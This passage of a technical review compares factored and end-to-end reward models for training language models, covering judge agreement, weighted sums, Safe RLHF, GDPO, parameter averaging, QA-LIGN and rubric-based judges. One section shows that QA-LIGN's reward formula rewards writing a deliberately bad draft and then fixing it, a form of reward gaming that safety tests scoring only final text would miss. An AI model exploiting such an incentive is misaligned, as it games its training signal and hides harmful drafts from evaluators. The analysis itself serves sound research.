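This was a strong result in 2024, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from splitting the reward. ArmoRM also had the ratings from eight datasets, further preference data, a correction for length and a new network with three hidden layers. An end-to-end model with the same additional data might have improved too. Another model built on Llama-3 8B compared the two responses directly, without named components, and scored 85.7. To measure the effect of splitting the reward, a researcher would train a single output on the same frozen features, with the same data and a similar correction for length.

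ArmoRM's components also depend on overall judgments, because the frozen features come from a model trained on overall preferences. The 19 regressions can therefore draw on anything that model learned to reward. A high gating weight on "honesty" shows that the honesty score mattered for that prompt, but not which features of the text produced the score.

### Agreeing on the components and choosing differently

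Two people who choose different answers may see different qualities in them, or may see the same qualities but value them differently. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tried to tell these explanations apart. The researchers collected 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 sources and asked 21 language-model judges which response in each pair was better overall. In separate requests, they asked which response had more of each of 87 components, such as clarity, humor and factual accuracy.

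Seven people also judged 23 selected pairs of answers. In one pair, the question was why a second batch of pancakes browns faster. One answer was a single sentence explaining that the pan is already hot. The other was three paragraphs long and also covered leftover batter and the type of pan. All seven agreed that the first was more concise and the second explained more, but two preferred the short answer and five preferred the long one.

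The pancake split looks like a disagreement about weights, but other explanations are possible. The raters answered only two component questions about this pair, and neither was about accuracy. They also gave their overall preference first, which may have influenced their component answers. Across all 23 pairs, they agreed on 92 percent of the component comparisons and 62 percent of the overall choices. Cao and colleagues chose pairs with clear differences, and chose 21 of them because language-model judges disagreed about them, so the result does not show how often people agree on the components but disagree overall.

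The results from language-model judges at first look similar. After excluding two small models that mostly chose whichever response came second, Cao and colleagues found that pairs of judges agreed on 85.9 percent of component comparisons even when they chose different winners. But this figure includes only the 22 percent of comparisons in which each judge kept its answer when the responses were swapped. When judges read the responses in only one order, agreement fell to 69.5 percent. Across all pairs of responses, reading in one order also removed the advantage of components. Judges agreed on 76.5 percent of component comparisons and 76.7 percent of overall choices.

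Judges also agreed less on some of the components that mattered most. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on factual accuracy 64.2 percent of the time and on the correctness of the final answer 66.0 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. So their disagreement over winners comes partly from disagreement about the components.

Judges also differ in how they weight the components. Cao and colleagues fitted a set of 87 weights to each judge's own choices. Weights fitted to two halves of the same judge's data had correlations of 0.84 to 0.97, while weights from different judges had an average correlation of 0.61. That average fell to 0.58 when every fit used the same majority verdicts on the components, so the judges' different readings of the responses cannot explain the different weights. In these fits, six of the 19 judges gave their largest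 positive weight to calibration. Gemma-3-27B weighted empathy above correctness, and Gemma-4-31B weighted following instructions above correctness.

In a more direct test, the researchers selected cases in which two judges had both answered at least 20 of the same components consistently and agreed on all of them. The judges still chose different winners 14.5 percent of the time, compared with 21.8 percent when they disagreed on at least one component. The first figure fell to 7.5 percent with a minimum of 40 shared components. The stricter rule also changes which pairs are included, but the drop suggests that unmeasured differences between the judges caused some of the remaining disagreement.

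The component questions also recorded only which response had more of a quality, not how much more. Two readers can agree on the direction of every difference and use the same weights, yet choose different responses. Suppose both use weights of 3 for accuracy and 1 for clarity, and both find A more accurate but B clearer, with a clarity gap of 0.5. The first reader sees an accuracy gap of 0.3, so A wins by 0.4. The second sees an accuracy gap of 0.1, so B wins by 0.2.

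### Adapting a judge by changing its weights

If much of the disagreement comes from weights, a developer may be able to adapt a judge to a new standard without retraining it. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's component verdicts and fitted new weights to the preference labels in each source. On held-out pairs, average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5 to 72.0 percent. Some of the gain came from a source in which the correct response was always plain and the wrong one heavily formatted, so penalizing formatting could be enough to pick the correct response. Without that source, the average gain was 4.0 percentage points.

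For four of the judges, the researchers compared new weights with fine-tuning, which uses the same labels to adjust the judge itself. The table shows the percentage of held-out labels each method matched when given either 256 labels from each source or all the training labels.

| Judge | Original | Fine-tuned, 256 labels | New weights, 256 labels | Fine-tuned, all labels | New weights, all labels |
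|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8 | 65.7 | 67.8 | 72.9 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7 | 66.4 | 70.8 | 73.5 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8 | 71.0 | 72.5 | 75.7 | 74.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.9 | 64.8 | 70.2 | 68.5 | 72.0 |

New weights did better than fine-tuning for all four judges when labels were scarce, but fine-tuning did better for three of the four when labels were plentiful. This is probably because a weighted sum has few parameters to fit but cannot represent interactions between components or priorities that change with the prompt. With 256 labels, there are only about three for each of the 87 weights, far fewer than Dawes recommends. The good results with so few labels do not contradict him, because the baseline was the original judge, not equal weights.

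### Whose weights to use

Fitted weights reproduce the priorities of whoever supplied the labels. In Cao and colleagues' data, choosing the more verbose response matched the labels 79 percent of the time in the Nectar dataset and 27 percent of the time in PPE Best-of-K. The datasets differ both in who or what labeled the responses and in how their creators selected them. A developer who pooled the two would get a weight on verbosity that suited neither dataset.

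Using a language model to supply the labels also changes the priorities they reflect. Sun and colleagues compared people's choices with those of three language-model judges on 500 of the votes in DSArena. People chose the report with more figures 13.0 percent more often than the judges did on average. The judges more often favored analyses with more tool calls and generated files, and their explanations emphasized validation and statistical support. The judges' priorities may be better for some purposes, but a reward fitted to their choices would not represent the users' preferences.

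Averaging has a similar problem when people's priorities really differ. Suppose half of a group weights accuracy and clarity at 3 and 1, and the other half at 1 and 3. Averaging gives weights of 2 and 2, which match nobody's. A developer can instead fit weights for each user, as Luo and colleagues did from a few comparisons, or fit them to a written standard, as Gaebler and colleagues did with Claude's constitution. But a single public policy needs one set of weights, which someone has to choose.

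Dawes describes how the city of Denver handled such a choice in the 1970s, when its police wanted a new type of bullet and civil liberties groups objected. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, asked the policymakers which effects mattered. The policymakers named three: stopping an attacker from returning fire, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. The researchers asked ballistics experts to rate each bullet on these effects. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers suggested equal ones. All sides accepted the resulting bullet, which stopped attackers more effectively than the one then in use and was less likely to cause injury.

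Equal weights were still a substantive choice. The ratings for injury and for risk to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so giving each a third of the weight meant that two thirds went to what was nearly a single component. The effect of this choice was limited, though, because all but eight of the bullets were worse than some other bullet in both stopping power and harm. Any sensible weighting would have chosen one of the remaining eight.

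## Training one policy on several rewards

In Denver, the weights were used only to rank existing bullets. A reward also trains a policy, so the weights affect which responses the policy learns to write. Multi-objective RLHF keeps the component rewards separate, so a developer can adjust the trade-off during or after training. The simplest method doesn't allow this, because it fixes a weighted sum before training, with weights set by hand or fitted to people's choices.

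### What a weighted sum cannot select

Suppose three responses to a prompt score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on accuracy and clarity. If accuracy has weight w and clarity has weight 1 − w, their total rewards are w, 1 − w and 0.45. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so no choice of weights gives the third response the highest reward, even though neither of the others beats it on both components.

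The Pareto front is the set of outcomes that cannot improve on one component without getting worse on another. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, explain geometrically why maximizing a weighted sum of rewards can miss some of these outcomes. The weights set the slope of a straight line, and maximizing the sum moves that line outward until it last touches the available outcomes. The line never stops where the front curves inward, so no choice of weights selects the outcomes there.

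This limit is less serious for language models because they sample their responses. A policy that gives the first two responses equally often averages (0.5, 0.5), which is better than the third response on both components. But each reader gets only one response, and the mixed policy never gives one that is both accurate and clear, just as the medical policy never combined accuracy with a warning.

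Equal weights do not select the even mixture either, because every mixture of the first two responses has an average reward of 0.5. Raising the accuracy weight to 0.51 makes the first response the only optimal choice. A KL penalty makes the change less abrupt. With a penalty of strength β, the optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β). With equal starting probabilities, equal weights and β = 0.1, the three responses have probabilities of 0.38, 0.38 and 0.23. Raising the accuracy weight to 0.51 changes these only to 0.42, 0.35 and 0.23.

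Another rule, Tchebycheff scalarization, can select the third response. It minimizes the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal score z:

max over k of w_k · (z_k − c_k)

With weights of 0.5 and an ideal of 1, the shortfall is 0.5 for each of the first two responses and 0.275 for the third. If the developer applies the rule to average scores instead, the even mixture has the smallest shortfall, at 0.25. The developer must therefore decide whether the balance should hold in every response or only on average. The survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) notes that the rule can reach the whole front, but taking a maximum makes training slower.

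Researchers disagree on how much the limit matters in practice. Lu and colleagues consider it critical for language models. *Harmony Harness* (2026), which optimizes the software around AI agents, found hardly any trade-off on one security benchmark. By the last generation, one design was best on both objectives.

Lu and colleagues' remedy is to change the reward during training. One version multiplies the whole reward by a larger factor when the policy extends the known Pareto front, which leaves the ratios between the weights unchanged. They tested it on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity. It improved the average on all three in four of nine comparisons with fixed weights, but at least one got worse in the other five. A second version shifts the weights toward objectives where further learning seems most useful.

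### A limit with an adjustable penalty

Some components are easier to express as limits than as weights. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, had crowdworkers compare responses separately on helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a reward model R on the helpfulness labels and a cost model C on the harmlessness labels, with positive costs for harmful responses and negative costs for harmless ones. The policy then had to

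maximize average R, subject to average C + d ≤ 0

where d sets how strict the limit is. Training turns the limit into a penalty with a multiplier λ:

objective = average R − λ · (average C + d)

The developer sets a limit on the average cost, and the algorithm finds the weight λ by alternating between improving the policy and updating λ. If the average cost exceeds the limit, λ rises and harmlessness counts for more. Once the policy meets the limit, λ falls and training can focus more on helpfulness.

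Dai and colleagues compared this method with seven fixed weights on harmlessness, from 0.01 to 100, using GPT-4 as the judge. Very high and very low weights improved one objective at the expense of the other, and the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable multiplier. A policy they trained on single overall preferences became much more helpful, but its harmlessness improved far less than with separate labels. Annotators also agreed more often on the separate questions, 69.0 percent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 percent on safety, compared with 61.7 percent on overall preference.

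After three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses fell from 53.1 to 2.5 percent. This drop is measured between the untrained policy and the final one, and the later rounds added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers. It therefore does not measure the benefit of separating the rewards. The results also date from 2023 and come from a model with 7 billion parameters.

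The main weakness is that the limit applies to the average cost. If d is zero, nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 9 meet it exactly. Several successors address this. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF (2025) replaces the average limit with a high-confidence guarantee, and RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes replacing the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty. The original method remains in use, and *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends it to models that work with images as well as text.

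### Rewards for parts of a response

A reward can also show where a response went wrong. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had people mark the errors in answers to factual questions. They trained one reward model to detect irrelevant or repetitive phrases, another to detect false or unverifiable sentences, and a third to score the completeness of the whole answer. The reward for the token at position t is

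r_t = Σ_k w_k · R_k(segment ending at t) − KL penalty

When each sentence is scored as it ends, a false second sentence lowers the reward for that sentence but not for the first. An end-to-end reward comes only after the whole answer.

Wu and colleagues compared the method with an end-to-end reward trained on overall preferences from the same annotators, who spent about six minutes per question on either kind of feedback. On 200 test questions, people preferred the fine-grained method's answers 30.5 percent of the time and the end-to-end method's 24.5 percent, with ties in 45 percent. The difference is 12 questions, which could easily be chance. The results for completeness were clearer, as the fine-grained method won 19.5 percent of comparisons and lost 9.5 percent. The fine-grained policy also made fewer factual errors.

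The comparison splits the reward by component and by position at the same time. In a separate experiment on toxic language, which had only one component, scoring toxicity after every sentence instead of once at the end reduced the average worst-case toxicity from 0.130 to 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the benefit for factual questions may therefore come from locating errors rather than from separating them by type.

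Wu and colleagues could control the answers by changing the reward weights. When they halved the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2, the average answer became 46 percent longer. The share of sentences that passed the factuality model rose from 76 to 86 percent, while the share of phrases that passed the relevance model fell from 64 to 43 percent. When they removed the relevance reward, the policy copied long passages from its source documents.

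### Normalizing each reward separately

Newer multi-reward methods usually score whole responses and train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and calculates an advantage for each one:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. With several components, developers commonly add up the scores and normalize the sum. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, showed that this can hide which component improved. Their alternative, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), normalizes each component within the group before adding them up. Here is an example with four responses, scored on correctness and format:

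| Response | Correct | Format | GRPO advantage | Correctness, normalized | Format, normalized | GDPO sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 | −0.87 | 0.63 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.87 | 0.37 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.87 | 0.37 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | −0.50 | −0.87 | −1.37 |

GRPO reinforces the correct answer and the two well-formatted wrong answers equally. GDPO reinforces the correct answer more because correctness was rarer in this group. GDPO then normalizes the sums again across all prompts in the training batch, so that adding components does not make the updates larger.

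GDPO also distinguishes between groups that GRPO treats the same. If one of two responses scores zero on both components, GRPO gives the other an advantage of 0.71 whether it meets one component or both. GDPO gives it 0.71 for one and 1.41 for both. But GDPO does not preserve every difference. If three responses score 1, 1 and 0 on one component and 0, 0 and 1 on another, the normalized scores, equally weighted, sum to zero for every response, although Liu and colleagues write that GDPO gives non-zero advantages in this case.

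In a task that required calling software tools, GDPO raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 30.2 to 32.8 percent and its rate of correct formatting from 76.3 to 80.7 percent, averaged over five training runs. With three rewards for programming, models trained with GDPO solved about as many problems as those trained with GRPO but produced fewer bugs and fewer overlong responses.

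The mathematics experiments tested whether weights can set priorities between two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Shortening the response was much easier than solving the problem, so the policies learned it first. Reducing the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.5 had little effect on the share of responses over the limit. Liu and colleagues then gave the length reward only to correct answers. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

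| Training | Correct (%) | Over 4,000 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 85.6 |
| GRPO, length always rewarded | 50.2 | 2.1 |
| GDPO, length always rewarded | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| GRPO, length rewarded if correct | 53.3 | 29.2 |
| GDPO, length rewarded if correct | 57.7 | 12.3 |

Only the last version was more accurate than the original model. The competition has 30 problems a year, so a gap of a few points amounts to about one problem, even though the researchers sampled 16 answers to each. After they made the length reward conditional, changing its weight had a more predictable effect.

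Evidence from other groups is mixed. In *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), training an image generator on one of two rewards lowered the other, while GDPO raised both. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training runs, four variants of GDPO all did worse than a single reward that counted secondary components only for correct answers. One variant was unstable and another ran out of memory, so the poor results may be partly due to the implementation.

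Separate normalization also changes each component's weight from w_k to w_k/σ_k, where σ_k is the component's standard deviation, so the weights differ from prompt to prompt. If a judge's clarity scores for four responses differ by only a hundredth of a point, GDPO scales that difference up until it matters as much as the difference between right and wrong answers. This is a problem if the difference is only noise.

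### Choosing the trade-off after training

All these methods produce a policy with one trade-off. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, trained a separate copy of the same model on each reward and then averaged the copies' parameters, the numbers inside the network:

θ = λ_1 · θ_1 + λ_2 · θ_2 + … + λ_N · θ_N

The λs are shares that add up to 1, and a developer can change them without further training. Averaging two unrelated networks would normally produce a useless one, but these copies start from the same pretrained model and stay close to it. The averaged network therefore usually scores at least as high on each reward as the mean of the copies' separate scores.

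With five rewards, averaging takes only five training runs. Training a separate policy for each combination would take 1,001 runs if the shares vary in steps of 0.1.

Rame and colleagues compared the averaged policies with policies trained directly on weighted sums. They measured how far each set of policies fell short of an ideal point, so lower scores are better. Averaging scored 0.367 on news summaries, compared with 0.340 for direct training, and 1.176 on summaries of Reddit posts, compared with 1.186. These results are good evidence that averaging can replace many training runs, but not that separate rewards are better than one learned end to end. In the summarization tests, one reward was for completeness and the other for factual accuracy. In several other language tests, every reward model judged whether the answer was adequate, so those tests did not involve a trade-off between different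 components.

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) combines predictions instead of parameters. Its method, PRISM, trains one model with a different learned prefix for each reward, plus a prefix that represents bad responses of any kind. For every token, the model runs once with each prefix. PRISM adds up the predictions for the rewards, using weights the developer can change at any time, and subtracts the prediction for bad responses. The computation for each token therefore grows with the number of rewards, whereas an averaged policy needs no more computation than a single model.

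Liang and colleagues trained small models to answer science questions correctly and in a required format. The table shows what percentage of the models' answers to GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, met both requirements.

| Model | GRPO, summed reward | GDPO | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 6.3 | 8.7 | 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 21.2 | 21.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.5 | 26.8 | 28.6 |

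Most of the large gain in the first row came from formatting. With PRISM, 81 percent of answers were correctly formatted, up from 26 percent with GDPO, but accuracy rose only from 28 to 33 percent. PRISM's advantage over GDPO was small for the largest model. GDPO did about as well as a summed reward for both Qwen models, which suggests that its benefit depends on the task and the model.

### A constitution broken into questions

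Most of these experiments use two or three rewards. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2025), in *QA-LIGN*, started with many more. Language models turned three principles (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) into 167 questions, which the researchers grouped into 40 dimensions. Some questions are yes-or-no gates, and a dimension scores −1 if the response fails any of its gates. Otherwise, the dimension takes the lowest of its graded scores. Averaging the dimensions within each principle gives three scores between −1 and 1, and the reward for an answer is

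r = min(harmlessness, average of the three scores)

A response that scores 1 on helpfulness, 1 on honesty and −0.5 on harmlessness has an average of 0.5, but its reward is −0.5. Helpfulness cannot make up for harm here, although it could in a weighted sum. But the method reduces all 167 answers to one number before GRPO normalizes it, so the policy's training does not keep the components separate.

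Dineen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with its safety training removed. They compared the result with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. The table shows results as percentages, and lower is better.

| Measure | DPO, 100 steps | DPO, 800 steps | QA-LIGN, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, six general safety tests | 34.9 | 18.4 | 18.7 |
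| Unsafe responses, HarmBench attacks | 67.3 | 43.0 | 51.8 |
| Harmless requests refused | 4.8 | 6.5 | 0.7 |

QA-LIGN was much safer than DPO with the same number of steps, and it refused fewer harmless requests than either version. After the safety training, it also solved about 4 percent more school mathematics problems than the starting model. But each step took more computation. By the researchers' formula, each update needs 167 × 5 × 16, or 13,360, calls to the judge. The policy also writes a draft, criticizes it and revises it before answering. The researchers did not compare QA-LIGN with the same procedure using a single overall score, so the results do not show how much the separate questions helped.

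The published formula also reveals an unwanted incentive. Let R_1 be the reward for the draft and R_2 the reward for the revision. When the revision is better, the total is

R_1 + R_2 + 10 · (R_2 − R_1) = 11 · R_2 − 9 · R_1

A revision worth 0.8 gets a reward of 17.8 after a draft worth −1, but only 1.6 after a draft also worth 0.8. The policy therefore gains by writing a bad draft and fixing it. Dineen and colleagues found that harmful drafts persisted and expected longer training to solve this, but given this formula, it might not. The safety tests would not detect the problem because they scored only the text after the policy's self-criticism.

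### How much control developers gain

These experiments show that developers can change a policy's behavior by changing how they combine its rewards, but adjusting a weight doesn't reliably control the size of the change. A small change to one weight made Wu and colleagues' policy write much longer answers, while halving the length weight hardly affected Liu and colleagues' policies. Developers can express a priority more directly with limits and conditional rewards, but they still have to measure what the policy does.

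There is less evidence that separate rewards produce better responses than an end-to-end reward. Dai et al. and Wu et al. made that comparison in 2023, with models that are small by current standards. The later studies mostly compare ways of combining separate rewards.

It is also unclear whether this control extends to long lists of components. Three components have 3 pairs that could conflict, while the 89 criteria that Gaebler and colleagues used have 3,916. Normalizing each component separately could also dilute the important ones. If 89 components are uncorrelated and have equal weights, each contributes about 1 percent of the variation in GDPO's sum, compared with a third when there are three. *What Broke & Why* attributes the failure of a run with only five rewards to this kind of dilution. Averaging parameters needs one training run per component, and Rame and colleagues tested it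 with no more than five components. A developer with dozens of components could group them under a few principles, as Dineen and colleagues did, but would then control only the balance between groups, not the balance within them.

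## Factored and end-to-end reward models compared on new data

A policy keeps producing new responses during training, so a reward model has to score text unlike its own training data. Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models performed better than an end-to-end model when the backgrounds of bird photographs changed, which is one reason to expect factored rewards to generalize better. A fair test for language would compare two reward models that differ only in design, with the same training data, base model (the language model that a developer adapts) and amount of computation. Most published comparisons match only one or two of these.

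### Fourteen weights or three billion parameters

Go and colleagues built both reward models from the same base model, the 3-billion-parameter language model Flan-T5-XL, and the same data, 20,000 comparisons from each of two datasets. HH-RLHF contains conversations with an AI assistant, and SHP contains replies to questions posted online. For the factored design, they used Flan-T5 unchanged to grade responses on 13 features, such as factuality, readability and having enough detail. They used the comparisons only to fit 14 weights, one for each feature and one for response length. For the end-to-end design, they trained the whole network on the comparisons. The factored model runs Flan-T5 13 times per response, while the end-to-end model runs it once but needs hours of training.

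One experiment measured how much each design depends on its training sample. For each design, Go and colleagues trained two models, A and B, on separate sets of 10,000 comparisons. A small policy generated up to 256 responses to each of 100 prompts, and the researchers compared A's and B's scores for the response that A scored highest. As the number of responses grew, the gap between the two scores became large in the end-to-end design but stayed small in the factored design.

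A gap like this appears whenever someone selects by a noisy score. Suppose each score is the response's true quality plus a random error of equal variance. The highest of 256 scores from A is then about 4 standard deviations of quality above average. On average, half of that lead is error, and because B's errors are unrelated to A's, the same response's average score from B is only about 2. If the error has a tenth of the variance of quality, the selected response scores about 3.0 under A and 2.7 under B.

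The factored model has smaller errors of this kind because it fits only 14 weights. With 10,000 comparisons, there are about 700 per weight, so a few odd ones hardly change it. The factored models already agreed well with each other when trained on about 500 comparisons, or 36 per weight. The end-to-end model adjusts 3 billion parameters using the same 10,000 comparisons, so it can also learn accidental patterns that the other training set lacks, such as a phrase that happens to appear in many preferred responses.

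Agreement between A and B does not show that either is right, since even a reward that only counted words would pass the test perfectly. Both factored models use the same 13 feature scores, so if Flan-T5 rates confident answers too highly, both models share that error and the test does not detect it.

A second experiment avoids this problem by checking against a gold score, as Gao and colleagues did. Existing reward models trained on more data provided the gold scores and labeled the comparisons for both designs. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the gold and proxy scores always rose together as the number of responses increased. On HH-RLHF, the correlation was 0.93 for the factored design and 0.67 for the end-to-end design. On SHP, it was 0.93 and 0.06, so optimizing the end-to-end score there did not reliably raise the gold score.

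Finally, each reward model picked the best of 16 responses, and Claude 2, a language model from Anthropic, compared that response with a random one from the same 16. The table shows how often Claude 2 preferred the reward model's choice, with standard errors over ten trials. The GPT-3.5 version had only one trial.

| Reward model | HH-RLHF | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, Flan-T5 | 0.588 ± 0.030 | 0.564 ± 0.037 |
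| Factored, Flan-T5 | 0.742 ± 0.034 | 0.580 ± 0.045 |
| Factored, GPT-3.5 | 0.810 | 0.672 |
| End-to-end, with more training data | 0.829 ± 0.050 | 0.619 ± 0.060 |

On HH-RLHF, the factored design was clearly better than the end-to-end one with the same base model and data. On SHP, the difference of 0.016 is well within the error, even though the factored design had looked far more robust in the gold-score experiment. The last row shows that an end-to-end model can catch up when it has more data.

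The evaluation may have favored the factored design. Claude's instructions were to rate helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, which all resemble features on the list of 13. The policy was also weak, with only 780 million parameters.

The fitted weights were less stable than the predictions. On HH-RLHF, readability had a weight of +0.18 when GPT-3.5 graded the features and −0.12 when Flan-T5 did. Most of the features are positively correlated, which makes their separate weights uncertain. A developer who read only the Flan-T5 weights might wrongly conclude that people dislike readable answers.

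### Five ratings, one rating or a comparison

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) came closer to a controlled comparison, with a much larger base model and careful human labels. Annotators rated each response on HelpSteer2's five components, then said which of the two responses to each prompt they preferred and how strongly. The researchers could therefore train different reward models on the same prompts and responses, all starting from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The training set had 6,766 comparisons.

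They also tried a version of the Bradley–Terry loss that makes strong preferences count for more:

loss = −m · log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Here m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, which has 2,985 test pairs.

| What the reward model learned from | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ratings of all five components | 92.4 |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 |
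| Comparisons, ordinary loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then comparisons with scaled loss | 93.7 |

The first two rows test factoring most directly, because their models differ only in how many ratings they learned to predict. Adding four components lowered accuracy slightly, but the drop could easily be due to chance. Helpfulness alone probably did so well because it is close to overall preference. The difference between two responses' helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the annotators' preferences.

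Learning from both ratings and comparisons worked best. Annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5 percent of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, so the comparisons contained information that the ratings lacked. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues raised their best score to 94.1 by moving the model's parameters further in the direction they had moved during the second stage of training. SMORM, a later design, trains on ratings and comparisons together.

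RewardBench is an imperfect measure of differences this small, because some of its labels came from GPT-4 and preference labels can be biased. In one category, a competing reward model led the 94.1 percent model by 11 to 19 points on the parts labeled by GPT-4, but by at most 2.2 points on the parts labeled by humans. The competing model was trained partly on GPT-4's judgments, which may explain why its lead was larger on the GPT-4-labeled parts.

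### What more preference data can do

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for end-to-end rewards in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They gathered 40 million preference pairs, kept 26 million after checking, and used the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss to train eight reward models without named components. Their best model trained only on the 26 million pairs has 8 billion parameters and averaged 85.8 percent on seven benchmarks. ArmoRM, the 19-component model of about the same size, averaged 67.4 percent. These results show that an end-to-end reward can generalize well to many kinds of new test. They don't show that factoring hurts, because ArmoRM dates from 2024 and had far less data.

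The new model also did well at recognizing the better content when style varies, which is supposed to be a weakness of end-to-end reward models. On the hardest comparisons in RM-Bench, which tests this ability, style favors the wrong answer. The new model was right on 86.5 percent of them, compared with 55.8 percent for ArmoRM and 42.1 percent for the team's earlier 27-billion-parameter end-to-end model, which did worse than guessing. Learning from overall judgments therefore doesn't have to produce a preference for style over content.

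Data quality mattered more than quantity. In an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve the reward model. Training on about 290,000 checked pairs was enough to beat the best previous open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

For each pair, a language model listed the qualities that a good response should have and wrote a short guideline for the annotators who checked it. In one experiment, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the reward model's average score from 71.0 to 71.4. Adding the criteria raised the score to 72.1, and adding search engines and other tools raised it to 74.2. The finished reward model returns a single number, but the people who labeled its data had considered separate qualities.

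The base model also made a large difference. With the same 26 million pairs, the version built on Llama-3.1-8B averaged 85.8 and the one built on Qwen3-8B averaged 79.3. This 6.5-point gap is larger than many of the margins studies report between designs, so comparing designs that use different base models provides weak evidence about factoring.

### Criteria written for each pair

Two systems from 2026 write new criteria for every pair of responses. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, use an unmodified language model as the judge. Their system, OpenRS, works in four steps:

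1. The judge lists the meaningful differences between the two responses.
2. It writes weighted criteria for those differences, following a general guideline called the meta-rubric.
3. It compares the responses on each criterion and gives a score v from −2 to 2.
4. A program outside the judge computes the weighted average, Σ w_k · v_k / Σ w_k.

OpenRS repeats this with the responses in the opposite order and records a preference only if both results agree. The judge needs no training, but a search algorithm trains the meta-rubric by editing it and keeping the edits that best match about 2,000 human-labeled pairs.

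Jia and colleagues tested OpenRS on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench that requires a reward model to find the best of several responses. Its six categories are factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and handling equally good answers. These were among the leading published scores by August 2026, with some smaller and older models for comparison:

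| System | Design | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRS, Qwen3-235B | Criteria for each pair | 90.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B, 40 million pairs | End-to-end | 86.5 |
| OpenRS, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Criteria for each pair | 85.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B, 26 million pairs | End-to-end | 84.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-8B, 26 million pairs | End-to-end | 78.2 |
| OpenRS, Qwen3-8B | Criteria for each pair | 75.1 |
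| ArmoRM, Llama 8B | 19 fixed components | 66.5 |

None of these systems uses the strongest proprietary models of late 2026, so testing those models could change the order. Jia and colleagues report that OpenRS leads the best open end-to-end model by 6.6 points, but they compare it with the 26-million-pair version. OpenRS leads the 40-million-pair version by 4.2 points and loses to it on RM-Bench, 93.0 to 96.0. In both comparisons, the OpenRS judge has 235 billion parameters and the end-to-end model has 8 billion.

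The comparison is fairer when both designs use Qwen3-8B:

| Benchmark | End-to-end | OpenRS |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 78.2 | 75.1 |
| Chinese part of PPE Preference | 76.4 | 73.5 |
| RM-Bench | 82.6 | 92.4 |
| JudgeBench | 73.4 | 89.5 |
| Average | 77.6 | 82.6 |

The end-to-end model won on two benchmarks and lost on the other two by larger margins. OpenRS was weakest on precise instruction following, where it scored 26.9 percent, compared with 49.1 percent for the end-to-end model. The end-to-end model was trained on 26 million pairs, which OpenRS did not need. But it uses less computation per comparison, because it reads each response once and returns a number, while OpenRS writes out differences, criteria and scores.

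The other system, CDRRM, uses a trained model to write the criteria and a separate judge to apply them. Liu, Yang and colleagues report that their best version, with 14 billion parameters, averaged 88.3 percent on three benchmarks, while the best end-to-end model in their comparison, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 81.4 percent. Most of the lead came from RM-Bench. Their comparison did not include Skywork-Reward-V2, which scored higher than CDRRM on RewardBench (93.7 to 92.0) but lower on RM-Bench (82.6 to 85.8) when both were built on Qwen3-8B. Those scores come from different papers, which makes small gaps hard to interpret. One older model scored 75.4 on RM-Bench in one paper and 70.9 in the other.

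### Which reward trains the better policy

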